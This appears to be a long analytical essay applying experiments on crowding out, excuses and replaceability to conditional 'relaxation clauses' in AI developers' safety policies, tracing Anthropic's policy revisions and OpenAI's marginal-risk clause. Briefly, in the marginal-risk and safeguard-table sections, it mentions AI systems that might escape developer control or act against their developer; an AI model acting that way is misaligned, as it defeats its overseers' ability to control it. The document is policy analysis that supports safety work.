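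A payment can reduce cooperation too. In 1970 the social scientist Richard Titmuss claimed that paying blood donors would make them less willing to give, and economists mostly replied that the payment would add to their altruism. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) tested Titmuss's claim on Swiss residents whose communities might have to host a nuclear waste site. According to a blog summary, Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% of the 305 residents in one survey were willing to accept the site, but only 24.6% were when the question included compensation. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The amount offered made no difference, so in the formula λc is large and λm is close to zero.

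The residents were answering a survey, and some of them may have taken the offer as a hint that the site was dangerous. Americans reacted less sharply to a similar proposal. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people nationwide for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*. They found that offering an annual payment did not significantly reduce opposition to a local site, but did not increase it either. Willingness to accept the site depended on the perceived risk to future generations and on trust in the Department of Energy.

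The evidence on blood donation itself mostly contradicts Titmuss. In a 2013 review of field studies, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that nearly all the rewards offered to donors increased donations. The rewards may still have crowded out some of the donors' other motives, since donations can rise overall even as those motives weaken, but a blood bank that needs donors can accept that.

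### Threats and control

A relaxation clause resembles a threat more than a price, because a rival sees it as a warning of what will follow if the rival drops its safeguards. In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) tested how threats affect voluntary cooperation. They paired anonymous players who met only once and had 10 units of money each. One player, the investor, could send any part of his money to the other, the trustee, and the experimenters tripled whatever he sent. The investor also named an amount he wanted back, and the trustee then returned as much or as little as he liked.

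In one version the investor could do nothing more. In another he could choose whether to announce a fine of 4 units for a trustee who returned less than he had asked for, and the trustee knew whether he had done so.

| | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but not threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Share of the tripled money returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor's final earnings (units) | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

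Investors who made the threat also sent less money, which may have annoyed their partners. But after Fehr and Rockenbach controlled for the sums sent and requested, the threat still reduced the amount partners returned by about 4.6 units.

The threat did more damage when investors asked for more than an equal share. Returning two-thirds of the tripled money left both players with the same amount. When investors asked for no more than that, trustees returned 35% under a threat and 43% when the investor had chosen not to make one, a difference that could be due to chance. When investors asked for more, the figures were 22% and 60%, and nearly half of the threatened trustees returned nothing. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that people resent a sanction when it serves the greed of whoever imposes it.

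Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied an even milder intervention, the low minimum in the giving game that Danilov and Sliwka later adapted. On average, players gave less when their partner imposed the minimum, although it could never have hurt the partner if players cared only about points. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. The partner's earnings did not fall steadily as control increased, presumably because a strict minimum gains more from selfish players than it loses from generous ones. *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, reports that most partners chose not to impose a minimum.

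This result has not held up well. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment three times, with 364 participants and the low and medium minimums, and report findings that largely conflict with the original. Imposing a minimum made some people less generous, but usually only slightly. Other researchers added an informal agreement between the players and found that a minimum still made people less generous when it bound only one player, but not when it bound both. That is encouraging for safety clauses that hold each company to the same standard.

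### Incentives that strengthen motives

Incentives can also strengthen moral motives, an effect economists call crowding in. Cardenas ran an experiment in which Colombian villagers who depended on a shared ecosystem for their living could take from a common resource. Without a fine, they took 44% less than the amount that would have earned them the most. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than the amount that would have earned them the most after accounting for the fine. A large fine worked no better than a small one, so Cardenas interpreted the fine as a signal that reminded people of what they had in common.

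Bowles and Polanía-Reyes find crowding in less often than crowding out, in about three in ten of their studies. It occurs, for example, when members of a group spend their own money to fine others who contribute nothing. These punishers gain little, unlike the investors who demanded more than an equal share. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, argues that Swiss citizens who can vote on policies in referendums tend to have more civic virtue, which suggests that people feel more committed to rules they helped to make. Individuals also respond differently to incentives. In the economist Huffman's research on performance pay, a minority of workers reported that it had strengthened their motivation, so the overall effect may depend on who works at the company.

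Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge that it is hard to tell from these experiments how common crowding out is in ordinary economic life. Nearly all of the experiments involve sharing or a common good, where people have moral motives to lose. Ordinary paid work, such as cleaning hotel rooms, usually involves fewer such motives. AI safeguards are closer to the experiments than to ordinary paid work, since they cost the company money and mainly protect other people.

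### How much applies to a relaxation clause

None of these experiments tests a clause that makes one party's safeguards depend on a competitor's, so any conclusion about AI companies rests on analogy. The formula gives critics some reason for concern, because a relaxation clause pays nobody and so adds no direct incentive to offset any loss of moral motivation. If the existence of the clause weakened an engineer's moral motive by 30%, as in the example above, her total motivation would fall from 10 to 7.

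But a condition that doesn't involve money would probably weaken restraint less than a payment would. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini gave participants 60 shekels each to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. They offered some of them an additional 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer and didn't mention extra money to the rest. The participants offered 0.10 shekels did worse than every other group, including the one offered nothing extra. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that mentioning a payment is enough to make people see a task as a market exchange. A safety framework that mentions only competitors' safeguards offers staff no such payment, so they may go on seeing their work as they did before.

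Whether conditions turn restraint into a transaction depends on how they could affect people's motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe three ways an incentive can weaken a motive while the incentive is in force. It can carry bad news about whoever imposed it, make people feel controlled, or lead them to see the situation as one where they calculate and leave ethics aside. Feeling controlled is the least likely problem inside an AI company, because a relaxation clause gives staff and managers more freedom. Bad news is more plausible. A safety researcher who joined because she believed her employer would hold firm may read the clause as evidence that its leaders care less than she thought, and put in less effort herself.

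The claim that conditions turn restraint into a transaction depends mainly on the change from ethics to calculation. A hospital could add a sentence to its hygiene rules allowing surgeons to sterilize their instruments less thoroughly if the hospital across town did so first. No surgeon would earn money from this, but it would present infection as a matter of competitive position, and a young surgeon who read it on her first day might conclude that the hospital sees its patients in those terms. Her older colleagues would probably laugh at it, because they learned to sterilize instruments in medical school and answer to licensing boards and courts if they don't. AI developers have no comparable training or licence behind most of their safeguards, so a company's own policy has more influence on what its staff consider normal.

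The reason a company gives for the exception could matter as much as the exception. OpenAI's reason is that its own safeguards may achieve less after a rival's careless release. Someone who keeps safeguards in order to prevent deaths can accept this argument without becoming less moral, although they may doubt that the facts support it. The argument fails for anyone who thinks it wrong to release an unprotected dangerous model whatever others have done. If a company instead justified its clause by the customers it was losing, it would be telling staff that it would give up safety to keep customers.

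Conditions may also do less damage when they cover only part of a policy. Anthropic's staff could regard the conditional delays in Version 3 as negotiable and still treat the unconditional security measures as a duty, but they could also conclude that everything in the document is negotiable. Each experiment above involved a single task, so they provide no evidence on whether a condition attached to one duty weakens the others.

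For rivals, the experiment with threatened fines is the closest comparison. In its clause, OpenAI asks rivals only for safeguards comparable to its own. This is like asking for an equal share, and the threat of a fine did little measurable harm when the demand was of that kind. A leading company would be asking for more than its share if it threatened to drop its safeguards unless all its rivals stopped work while it carried on. Rivals who saw that demand as excessive might relax their own safeguards out of resentment, even if complying would have been in their interest.

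Trustees were most generous to investors who could have threatened a fine and chose not to. This is only weak support, by analogy, for the idea that a company could earn goodwill by omitting a relaxation clause that everyone knows it could have written. A trustee had just received money from the investor and could see that the investor had taken a risk. A company that sees its competitor hold back gets a market opportunity, and its executives may think they have been lucky rather than well treated.

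### Whose motives are at stake

A clause making restraint conditional could weaken the consciences of an AI company's staff, though the company itself has none. Safety researchers look for dangerous capabilities and argue for delay, engineers build the filters, managers set the deadlines, and a few executives decide whether to release the product. Some of these people care a great deal about public safety, as employees' open letters suggest, and others mainly want the product to succeed.

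If the formula is right, a clause takes the most moral motivation from the people who are most committed. Suppose a safety researcher has a moral motive of 10, a product manager has one of 2, and a clause removes 30% of each. The researcher loses 3 and the manager loses 0.6. The manager was mostly weighing costs anyway, so she will behave much as before. Critics who worry that a clause will corrupt a hard-nosed executive are therefore probably worried about the wrong person.

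The researcher's loss matters because a framework cannot specify all of her work. It can require a test of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, but not how persistently she tries to get past the filters or whether she reports a faint anomaly. Parents in Haifa had similar discretion because their contract did not cover lateness. A company could therefore keep all its written safeguards while the work behind them got worse, and outsiders comparing its published commitments from year to year would see no change.

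There is less evidence about professionals at work than about students, and most of the workplace evidence that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report comes from public services. In December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner retaliated by cancelling their holiday bonuses, and the next year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Some of them may have stopped seeing attendance as a duty, but many were plainly angry with their employer. Staff who felt betrayed by a new clause at their company could react similarly, and it would be hard to tell crowding out from protest.

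Hospitals reacted differently depending on what policymakers appealed to. Norway introduced fines to shorten hospital stays, but stays became longer. In England, a policy that appealed to managers' shame and pride rather than profit and loss shortened stays considerably. The English result offers some hope for Anthropic's general upleveling clause. An engineer who learns that a rival's filters are better than hers may take it as a challenge to her professional pride, and the comparison would then strengthen her motive.

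None of these professionals had to decide whether to keep a safety rule after a competitor dropped it, which is the situation a relaxation clause addresses. Medicine and aviation are imperfect guides for the same reason. Regulators there impose the main safety rules on all competitors at once, so an airline seldom faces a rival that has openly and lawfully dropped one.

### Whether the change would last

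A clause might influence people who join later even if it had little effect on current staff. In a model the review describes, Hwang and Bowles assume that people acquire values partly by copying what seems common around them. When an incentive rewards generous behavior, observers can no longer tell who acts from conviction, and they underestimate how many people do. In the model, conformity favors public-spirited values only if observers believe most people hold them. Suppose 60% of a company's staff would keep its safeguards on principle, but a clause leads new recruits to believe that only 45% would. Conformity would then work against the principle, even though most staff still hold it.

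As long as rivals behave well, outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a relaxation clause keeps its safeguards because it believes in them or because the clause's condition has not yet been met. New recruits should be harder to mislead than outsiders because they can talk to their colleagues.

The ambiguity also ends if a rival defects and the company keeps its safeguards anyway. The company's policy allowed its leaders to relax the safeguards, so keeping them shows more conviction than obeying an unconditional rule would. Like the fine that some investors chose not to threaten, a clause that a company visibly leaves unused could strengthen its staff's belief that safeguards are a duty.

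To find out whether a clause changes motives, researchers would have to study staff before any rival defects. After a defection, a company could weaken its safeguards simply because the clause permits it, even if nobody's values had changed. Researchers could ask the same employees before and after their company adopts a clause whether they would still defend a safeguard that a competitor had dropped, and measure how thoroughly they test models in the meantime. Repeating the questions would be especially useful if the company later deleted the clause. If support for safeguards recovered within weeks, that would suggest a change of framing. If it stayed low for years, among recruits as well as veterans, that would be much better evidence of lasting harm than four weeks of parents arriving late.

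## Whether a stated condition becomes an excuse

A relaxation clause can also serve as an excuse for people whose expectations and motives it doesn't change. Suppose an executive already wants to release a model before its safeguards are ready. She holds back because colleagues, regulators and journalists would conclude that she cares more about sales than public safety. If her company's policy contains a reason for early release that respectable people accept, she can release the model and expect a milder reaction.

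### How a reason lowers the social cost

*Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) models a person deciding whether to voice an unpopular opinion. Speaking gives her some satisfaction, but it harms her if the audience infers that she holds extreme views. A publicly known argument for her position gives the audience another explanation for why she spoke, so they infer less about her and the harm is smaller. An argument that only she knows may persuade her, but it does not reduce the harm. As the harm shrinks, moderates begin to speak too, so speaking reveals even less about anyone who does it.

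In an invented example, an executive would gain 6 from an early release and lose 8 in reputation, so she waits. If the company's policy lets observers blame the decision on a rival, and this halves the damage to her reputation, she would gain 6 and lose 4, so she releases early even though her view of the danger has not changed.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested the idea on 1,058 American Twitter users, all Democrats or independents. Everyone read an article by a Princeton criminologist arguing that more police officers mean less violent crime, then joined a campaign against "defunding the police". In a separate survey, 80% of Democrats expected a backlash if they took that position on social media. The researchers asked each person for permission to post a tweet about the campaign from their account, though they never posted any. One version said the person had seen the article before joining,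 and the other said after. Both were true, because everyone saw it both before and after joining, but only the first let readers think evidence had changed the person's mind. Sixty-six percent agreed to post the first version and 55% the second. For two less stigmatized causes, the order made no difference.

Other participants could then deny a $1 bonus to a person who had agreed to post. When the tweet said "after", 47% did so, compared with 40% when it said "before". Among conservatives asked to support deporting all illegal immigrants from Mexico, changing "after" to "before" raised willingness to post from 47% to 64%.

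The order of events probably matters for AI companies too. A company that relaxes its safeguards and only then cites a rival's actions seems to be making up a reason. If it had published a clause a year earlier allowing it to relax them in response to a rival, it could present the same decision as following its policy.

A reason provides cover only if the audience believes it could have changed someone's mind, and Bursztyn and colleagues warn that a reason from a disreputable source may backfire. Many observers will discount a clause that a company wrote for itself, but they would take it more seriously if an outside body such as METR had recommended it. Such a recommendation protects the company's reputation when it publishes the clause, and it also makes the clause a better excuse later.

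### Excuses that need no audience

People also look for excuses when nobody is judging them. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let students choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, students knew their own payments but not whether the stranger's had been swapped, which would make the $6 option better for both. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% did not. When the payments had not been swapped, fewer than 40% chose the equal split. In a third version, two students decided together, and the stranger received $1 only if both chose the selfish option. Either student could prevent that outcome, yet about two-thirds chose selfishly. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that many people are fair mainly when they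 cannot avoid feeling responsible.

A company with a matching clause like Anthropic's could benefit from not looking closely at its competitors, because it would then stay free of its duty. OpenAI would gain nothing from such ignorance, so the experiment is more of a warning about matching clauses than about OpenAI's relaxation clause.

Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied shared responsibility in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Some participants decided alone whether to take money and let a mouse be killed. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if anyone took the money, so one person's refusal could save the mice only if the other seven also refused. In an earlier experiment by Falk and Szech, 46% of people deciding alone had accepted €10 to let a mouse be killed. At that rate, the chance that all seven others would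 refuse is only about 1%. Significantly more participants took the money in groups than alone, largely because they believed their own refusal would not matter. A second experiment, about donations to charity, found the same effect, which grew when participants repeated the task.

### Whether a clear norm blocks the replacement excuse

A developer whose rival has already released a dangerous model can argue that its own restraint would save nobody. This is the replacement excuse. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people use it when a competitor is ready to take a profitable but unethical deal. They describe their data as consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits the excuse's effect. An earlier version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), went further and reported that participants did not use the excuse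 if a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could do so in their place. The published version's cautious wording suggests that this finding alone is not strong evidence.

If the finding holds, though, it gives critics a strong argument. "Never release an unprotected model that can help someone build a biological weapon" is a clear norm. A relaxation clause adds "unless somebody else already has", which makes the replacement excuse part of the rule that was supposed to block it.

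Even a clear norm may not be enough. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, describes laboratory markets in which every trade cancelled donations to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade a single unit. In another, each could trade up to three, but the market was also larger, so abstaining could still reduce the total number of trades. In the last, each trader could serve the whole market alone, so one person's abstaining did not reduce the total.

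| | One unit each | Three units each | Each can serve the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one person's restraint reduce the harm? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Participants who tried to trade for a tiny gain | 16% | 32% | 83% |

Participants in all three markets considered trading about equally inappropriate, so the norm had survived even though they had stopped following it. Traders were just as selfish when Ziegler and colleagues filled the market with people of middling moral preferences and told them this, so a few unscrupulous traders were not the cause. When the researchers led some traders to believe that more of the others were trading, those traders traded more themselves.

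For AI safety, this implies that executives could sincerely keep saying that dangerous models need safeguards while their companies dropped those safeguards. Surveys of industry opinion would not detect the change. But the last market resembles a situation in which several developers already offer the dangerous capability. A company that is alone at the frontier can still prevent harm by waiting, so it doesn't have this excuse.

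In that experiment, replaceable participants really had less influence, so the effect of the excuse is hard to isolate. Danzer and Holzmann (2025) changed only the wording in *Excuse My Behavior*. They offered 2,369 Germans hypothetical purchases that could have real consequences, such as a choice between a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train with much lower emissions. People who chose the flight might receive the €25 difference, while those who chose the train might trigger a donation to climate projects. Some participants also read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take the seat. In the preliminary results, this excuse raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points compared with participants who read nothing extra. Telling participants only that seats were available had no significant effect. The excuse also led participants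 to expect a larger share of the others to fly, by 3.7 points, so an excuse can also weaken the expectation that others will show restraint.

Another group read that their seat might stay empty, and the share choosing the flight rose by 12.1 percentage points. A company with a finished model can similarly argue that the training money is already spent and the model would otherwise sit unused.

*Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports a follow-up in which the effects of such excuses could persist, and correcting people's beliefs about others did not reliably remove them. In a separate experiment, a second buyer could purchase whatever the first one left. Total emissions rose, but mainly because second buyers bought what was left. First buyers seemed reluctant to buy everything just because someone else might buy the rest.

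A sentence offering an excuse changed choices by about 5 percentage points, while an actual loss of influence changed them by more than 50. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a rival's careless release would probably put far more pressure on a company than the clause that refers to such a release.

### The marginal-risk argument step by step

OpenAI's clause gives the replacement excuse a technical form. The marginal-risk argument behind it has four steps:

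1. A rival has released a system with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards.
2. Anyone who would misuse the company's own system can get the same help from the rival's.
3. Releasing the company's system with weaker safeguards therefore adds little harm.
4. A company may do something that adds little harm, at least if holding back is costly.

The second step is safest if the rival's system has no protection. Suppose the rival's filters stop 40% of the people who try to misuse it, and the company releases a system whose filters also stop 40%, independently of the rival's. Both systems will stop only 16% of the people who try both, so the share who get dangerous help rises from 60% to 84%, even though the company's system is no worse than the rival's. The increase is smaller if the two systems' filters tend to miss the same people.

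The rival may also fix its mistake. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can add filters or withdraw the model, which would leave the company that followed its example as the main source of danger. The argument for following the rival is stronger if the rival has published the model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall it.

The third step requires risks to overlap, as they do when two chatbots give the same recipe for a poison, but two AI systems that might escape their developers' control are separate dangers. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%, so the second system adds nearly as much risk as the first. OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking, but an honest estimate of the overall risk would rarely justify weaker safeguards against a loss of control.

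The fourth step is partly a moral claim, but it also depends on a baseline. "Little harm" compared with what?

### Ten small relaxations

Suppose two companies take turns to relax their safeguards, five times each. Every time, the company estimates that it is adding only 5% to the risk that exists at that moment, and cites the other's last step as the reason. The total depends on how the rule measures those steps. In the table, the risk at the start is 100:

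| Rule | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step may add 5% of the current risk | 105 | 128 | 163 |
| Each step may add 5% of the starting risk | 105 | 125 | 150 |
| All steps together may add 5% of the starting risk | 105 | 105 | 105 |

If each relaxation of a safety commitment may raise the current level of risk by up to 5%, ten relaxations can raise it by about 63%. Measuring each increase against the original level hardly helps, because ten relaxations can still add 50%. The drift stops only if the limit applies to the combined increase from all relaxations, including those by other companies.

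Rigorous confirmation, one of OpenAI's four conditions, would not stop this, because each company really has relaxed and the other can confirm it. Public acknowledgement, another of the conditions, would not stop it either, though it would let outsiders count the steps.

The condition about overall risk would stop the drift if OpenAI measured risk cumulatively from a fixed date, but the clause doesn't mention one. OpenAI could set a date for the marginal-risk test, as it does for other thresholds. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes thresholds that measure help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and help with AI research against the company's own researchers in 2024.

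The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is the most promising of the four. Suppose OpenAI's protection rates 80 out of 100 and a rival's drops to 60. OpenAI may then drop to 61. If the rival has the same clause, the decline ends there, because the rival can't use the clause to go lower while OpenAI is more protective. A rival without the clause can keep lowering its protection, and OpenAI may follow, staying just above it.

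The brake also fails if companies misjudge each other. Suppose each underrates the other's protection by 5 points. The rival, at 60, thinks OpenAI has fallen to 56, so it drops to 57 and believes it is still the more careful of the two. OpenAI mistakes that 57 for 52 and drops to 53. Each further move sets protection 4 points below the last, and both companies sincerely claim to be the more responsible one.

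Repetition alone might make it easier to relax a restraint. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated a well-known experiment that seemed to show that markets erode moral values, and found that repeated play caused the erosion. Ziegler and colleagues had participants repeat both their market and their individual decisions, and still found some erosion due to markets. The findings differ on the effect of markets, but neither gives any reason to expect a tenth relaxation to feel as serious as the first.

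### Who decides that a rival's safeguards are not comparable

Under its clause, OpenAI judges whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, although it benefits from finding that they are not. The standard for comparison is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk for not indicating how much assurance is enough. According to the same commentary, outside review happens only if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it.

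A rival could dispute the finding in good faith. It might have weaker filters but check the identity of every customer, or rely on security measures that it won't describe to a competitor. Developers protect their models in different ways, and they have no agreed scale for measuring overall protection.

Missing safety documentation makes it easier to use a stated condition as an excuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who describes a pattern of AI developers launching models well before the safety documentation they had promised, or without any. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. A competitor looking for an excuse to relax its own requirements could treat a missing report as proof that safeguards are missing. If "rigorously confirm"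 is to mean anything, that competitor has to treat a missing report as a lack of confirmation, even when that is inconvenient.

An independent evaluator with confidential access to both companies could settle most of these disputes. It could also reject a finding, which a company's leaders have little reason to do while the company is losing customers.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, objected to the policy's whole direction. "The race to the bottom is speeding up," he told Goldman and Kahn, adding that companies were racing to build uncontrollable AI despite admitting the risks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone".

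The most persuasive reply to these critics is *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that distrusts OpenAI as much as they do. It calls the marginal-risk section good, mainly because OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer and to share information that supports this claim. The commentary doubts that OpenAI would keep its safeguards at that level, but considers a public promise better than none. It adds that the section might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

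That last point shows how the mechanism from the Twitter experiment can benefit the public, since a reason that makes it easier for a company to relax its restraint also makes it easier to admit doing so. This is a better answer to the complaint about the clause than to Tegmark's complaint about the race, because a company that admits relaxing its restraint has still released the model, and the next company can cite that admission to justify doing the same.

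### When others' conduct releases someone from a duty

The objections so far have been to how the marginal-risk argument estimates added risk. Even if a rival's release did make a company's restraint almost useless, it would not follow that the company may abandon that restraint.

*Leviathan* (1651) contains Thomas Hobbes's classic argument for releasing people from obligations that others don't keep. Hobbes held that the laws of nature, such as keeping agreements and seeking peace, always bind in conscience, meaning that people must want them to take effect, but that people don't always have to act on them. Someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself "a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin, which Hobbes thought no law of nature could require.

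Hobbes's conditions are strict. He meant to excuse people who would otherwise be ruined, and four months of lost sales would rarely ruin a leading AI company. Since he thought the laws of nature still bind in conscience, a company that relaxes its restraint should also work for circumstances in which everyone can comply, such as by supporting regulation. Anthropic's former competitor clause included a promise of this kind. Hobbes also held that anyone who has enough assurance that others will keep the rules, but breaks them anyway, is seeking war. On that view, a company whose rivals are careful is obliged to be careful too. In *De Cive* he added that a few of the laws, including the one against cruelty, hold even in war because breaking them protects nobody.

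Businesspeople make a similar argument in less dramatic terms. Ziegler and colleagues mention two British politicians, Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016, who argued that if Britain stopped its arms industry, someone else would supply the weapons. The ethicist Ronald Green's 1991 paper *When Is "Everyone's Doing It" a Moral Justification?* proposes five conditions under which a manager can be justified in joining a widespread but undesirable practice, and tests them on business cases. But Green was writing about practices that are already prevalent. A single careless developer is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, even if four out of five companies keep their safeguards and "everyone's doing it" is false.

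Whether other people's defection excuses someone from a duty depends largely on what the duty is for. Some duties lose their point when others defect. If a fishing crew observes a quota to preserve the stock but other boats catch every fish it leaves, its restraint achieves nothing, and the crew has good reason to stop observing the quota and press for enforcement. Other duties are meant to stop us from seriously harming people ourselves, and these still hold when others defect. A pharmacist isn't justified in selling opioids to an addict just because the pharmacy next door does. If the addict died of an overdose, she would have supplied the fatal dose, and the addict might not have gone next door that evening.

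AI safeguards include both kinds, so a single clause covering all of them is too blunt:

| Safeguard | What remains of its point if one rival defects | Does the rival's conduct release the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a model to give society time to prepare | Little, if the rival's model is equally capable | Often |
| Filters against help with biological weapons | Some, unless the same help is freely available to everyone | Rarely, and only for what is already available |
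| Security against theft of a model | A good deal, unless thieves can already get an equivalent | Rarely |
| Controls on a model that might act against its developer | Nearly all | No |

Philosophers disagree about whether a company should keep a filter that prevents nothing. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would drop it and have the engineers work on something useful, while someone who believes in a duty not to take part in mass murder would keep it. In practice they should disagree less often, because a company can seldom be sure that its filter prevents nothing, and it has an interest in believing so. If the filter takes little money and work to maintain, uncertainty alone is a good enough reason to keep it.

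The delay in the first row is the defenders' strongest example. If Anthropic waited while an equally capable competitor went ahead, society might gain no time. Even so, the competitor's decision would justify only dropping the delay, not releasing the model without filters.

### A universal excuse

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects companies to ignore such distinctions. Writing about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, he fears that pointing to other companies will become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead, however great the risk, whenever stopping would be expensive. He notes that the previous version allowed lower safeguards only where another developer's conduct had already made the added risk from Anthropic small. As he reads the new policy, Anthropic is willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless others have committed not to. He also expects the change to embolden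 people who want to press ahead regardless.

In Anthropic's defense, the excuse is not quite universal. It doesn't apply to the delay the company promised while it leads, or to the protections it plans regardless of competitors. The model by Bursztyn and colleagues also suggests that a universal excuse would stop working. If a company would cite its rivals whatever they had done, observers can't learn from the excuse why it acted, so the excuse doesn't protect it from their judgment.

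That defense works only if outsiders check whether the excuse fits the facts. They can do this if a company names the rival, describes the missing safeguard and explains why its own restraint would no longer help. They can't test a general reference to competition, and after hearing it from several developers they may come to accept it as normal. Thezvi has at least made his own prediction testable by promising to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and is significantly worse off for it.

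## What is gained by stating the condition openly

A conditional promise should be compared with an unconditional one that the company may break once keeping it becomes expensive. It looks weak next to an unconditional promise that the company is certain to keep, but nobody can be certain of that when the company makes the promise. Anthropic has tried both approaches. It made a pledge in 2023 that sounded unconditional, qualified it a year later and replaced it in 2026.

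### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of the policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required security measures before training and protections against misuse before release. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before it could protect them, it would pause training or delay release until the protections were ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

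In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic rejected the marginal-risk argument, refusing to measure its models' danger against other companies' models because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. The fact that other models pose a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help defend against it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

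Anthropic promoted the pledge as firm. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

In 2023, a critic complained online that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and that he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. According to Habryka, some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Those conversations were private, but Drake Thomas,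 another Anthropic employee, has broadly confirmed this account. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, Thomas says that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgment and includes himself in the criticism.

### An exception in a footnote

By the time some of those statements were made, the exception had grown. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how it changed from a provision for emergencies into one that ordinary competition could trigger.

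| Version | What would release Anthropic from its stricter safeguards | What Anthropic would then owe the public |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | An extreme emergency caused by a clearly bad actor | Consultation with governments and a public explanation where possible |
| October 2024 | Another frontier developer passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | An admission of the overall risk, including its own, and a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate |
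| February 2026 | Nothing, since Anthropic now recommends most of the stricter safeguards to the industry without promising them | A published assessment of the risk and of its reasons for going ahead |

Williams and Freund point out that the 2024 exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and the main text remained strict. In the version adopted in March 2025, Anthropic promised to restrict release and further training if it could not show that its safeguards met the required standard. If temporary measures also failed, which it thought unlikely, it would withdraw the model or even delete its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It also planned to prepare staff for possible pauses. An employee who read the main text could honestly conclude that the company was bound to stop.

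Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts that the exception existed. He objects that Anthropic presented it as an emergency measure, which is very different from announcing that it would hold back only if every relevant competitor did too.

### The revision of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It kept its protections against biological and chemical misuse as an unconditional commitment. The old policy required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, but only for more dangerous models. Anthropic now recommends that level of security to the whole industry and supplements the recommendation with the conditional duties in Appendix A.

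The public got two new kinds of document in return. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that are "not hard commitments" but on which the company will publicly grade its progress. It also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Williams and Freund consider these reports a real improvement because they cover some models Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed.

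Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that this was a U-turn and said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be by 2026.

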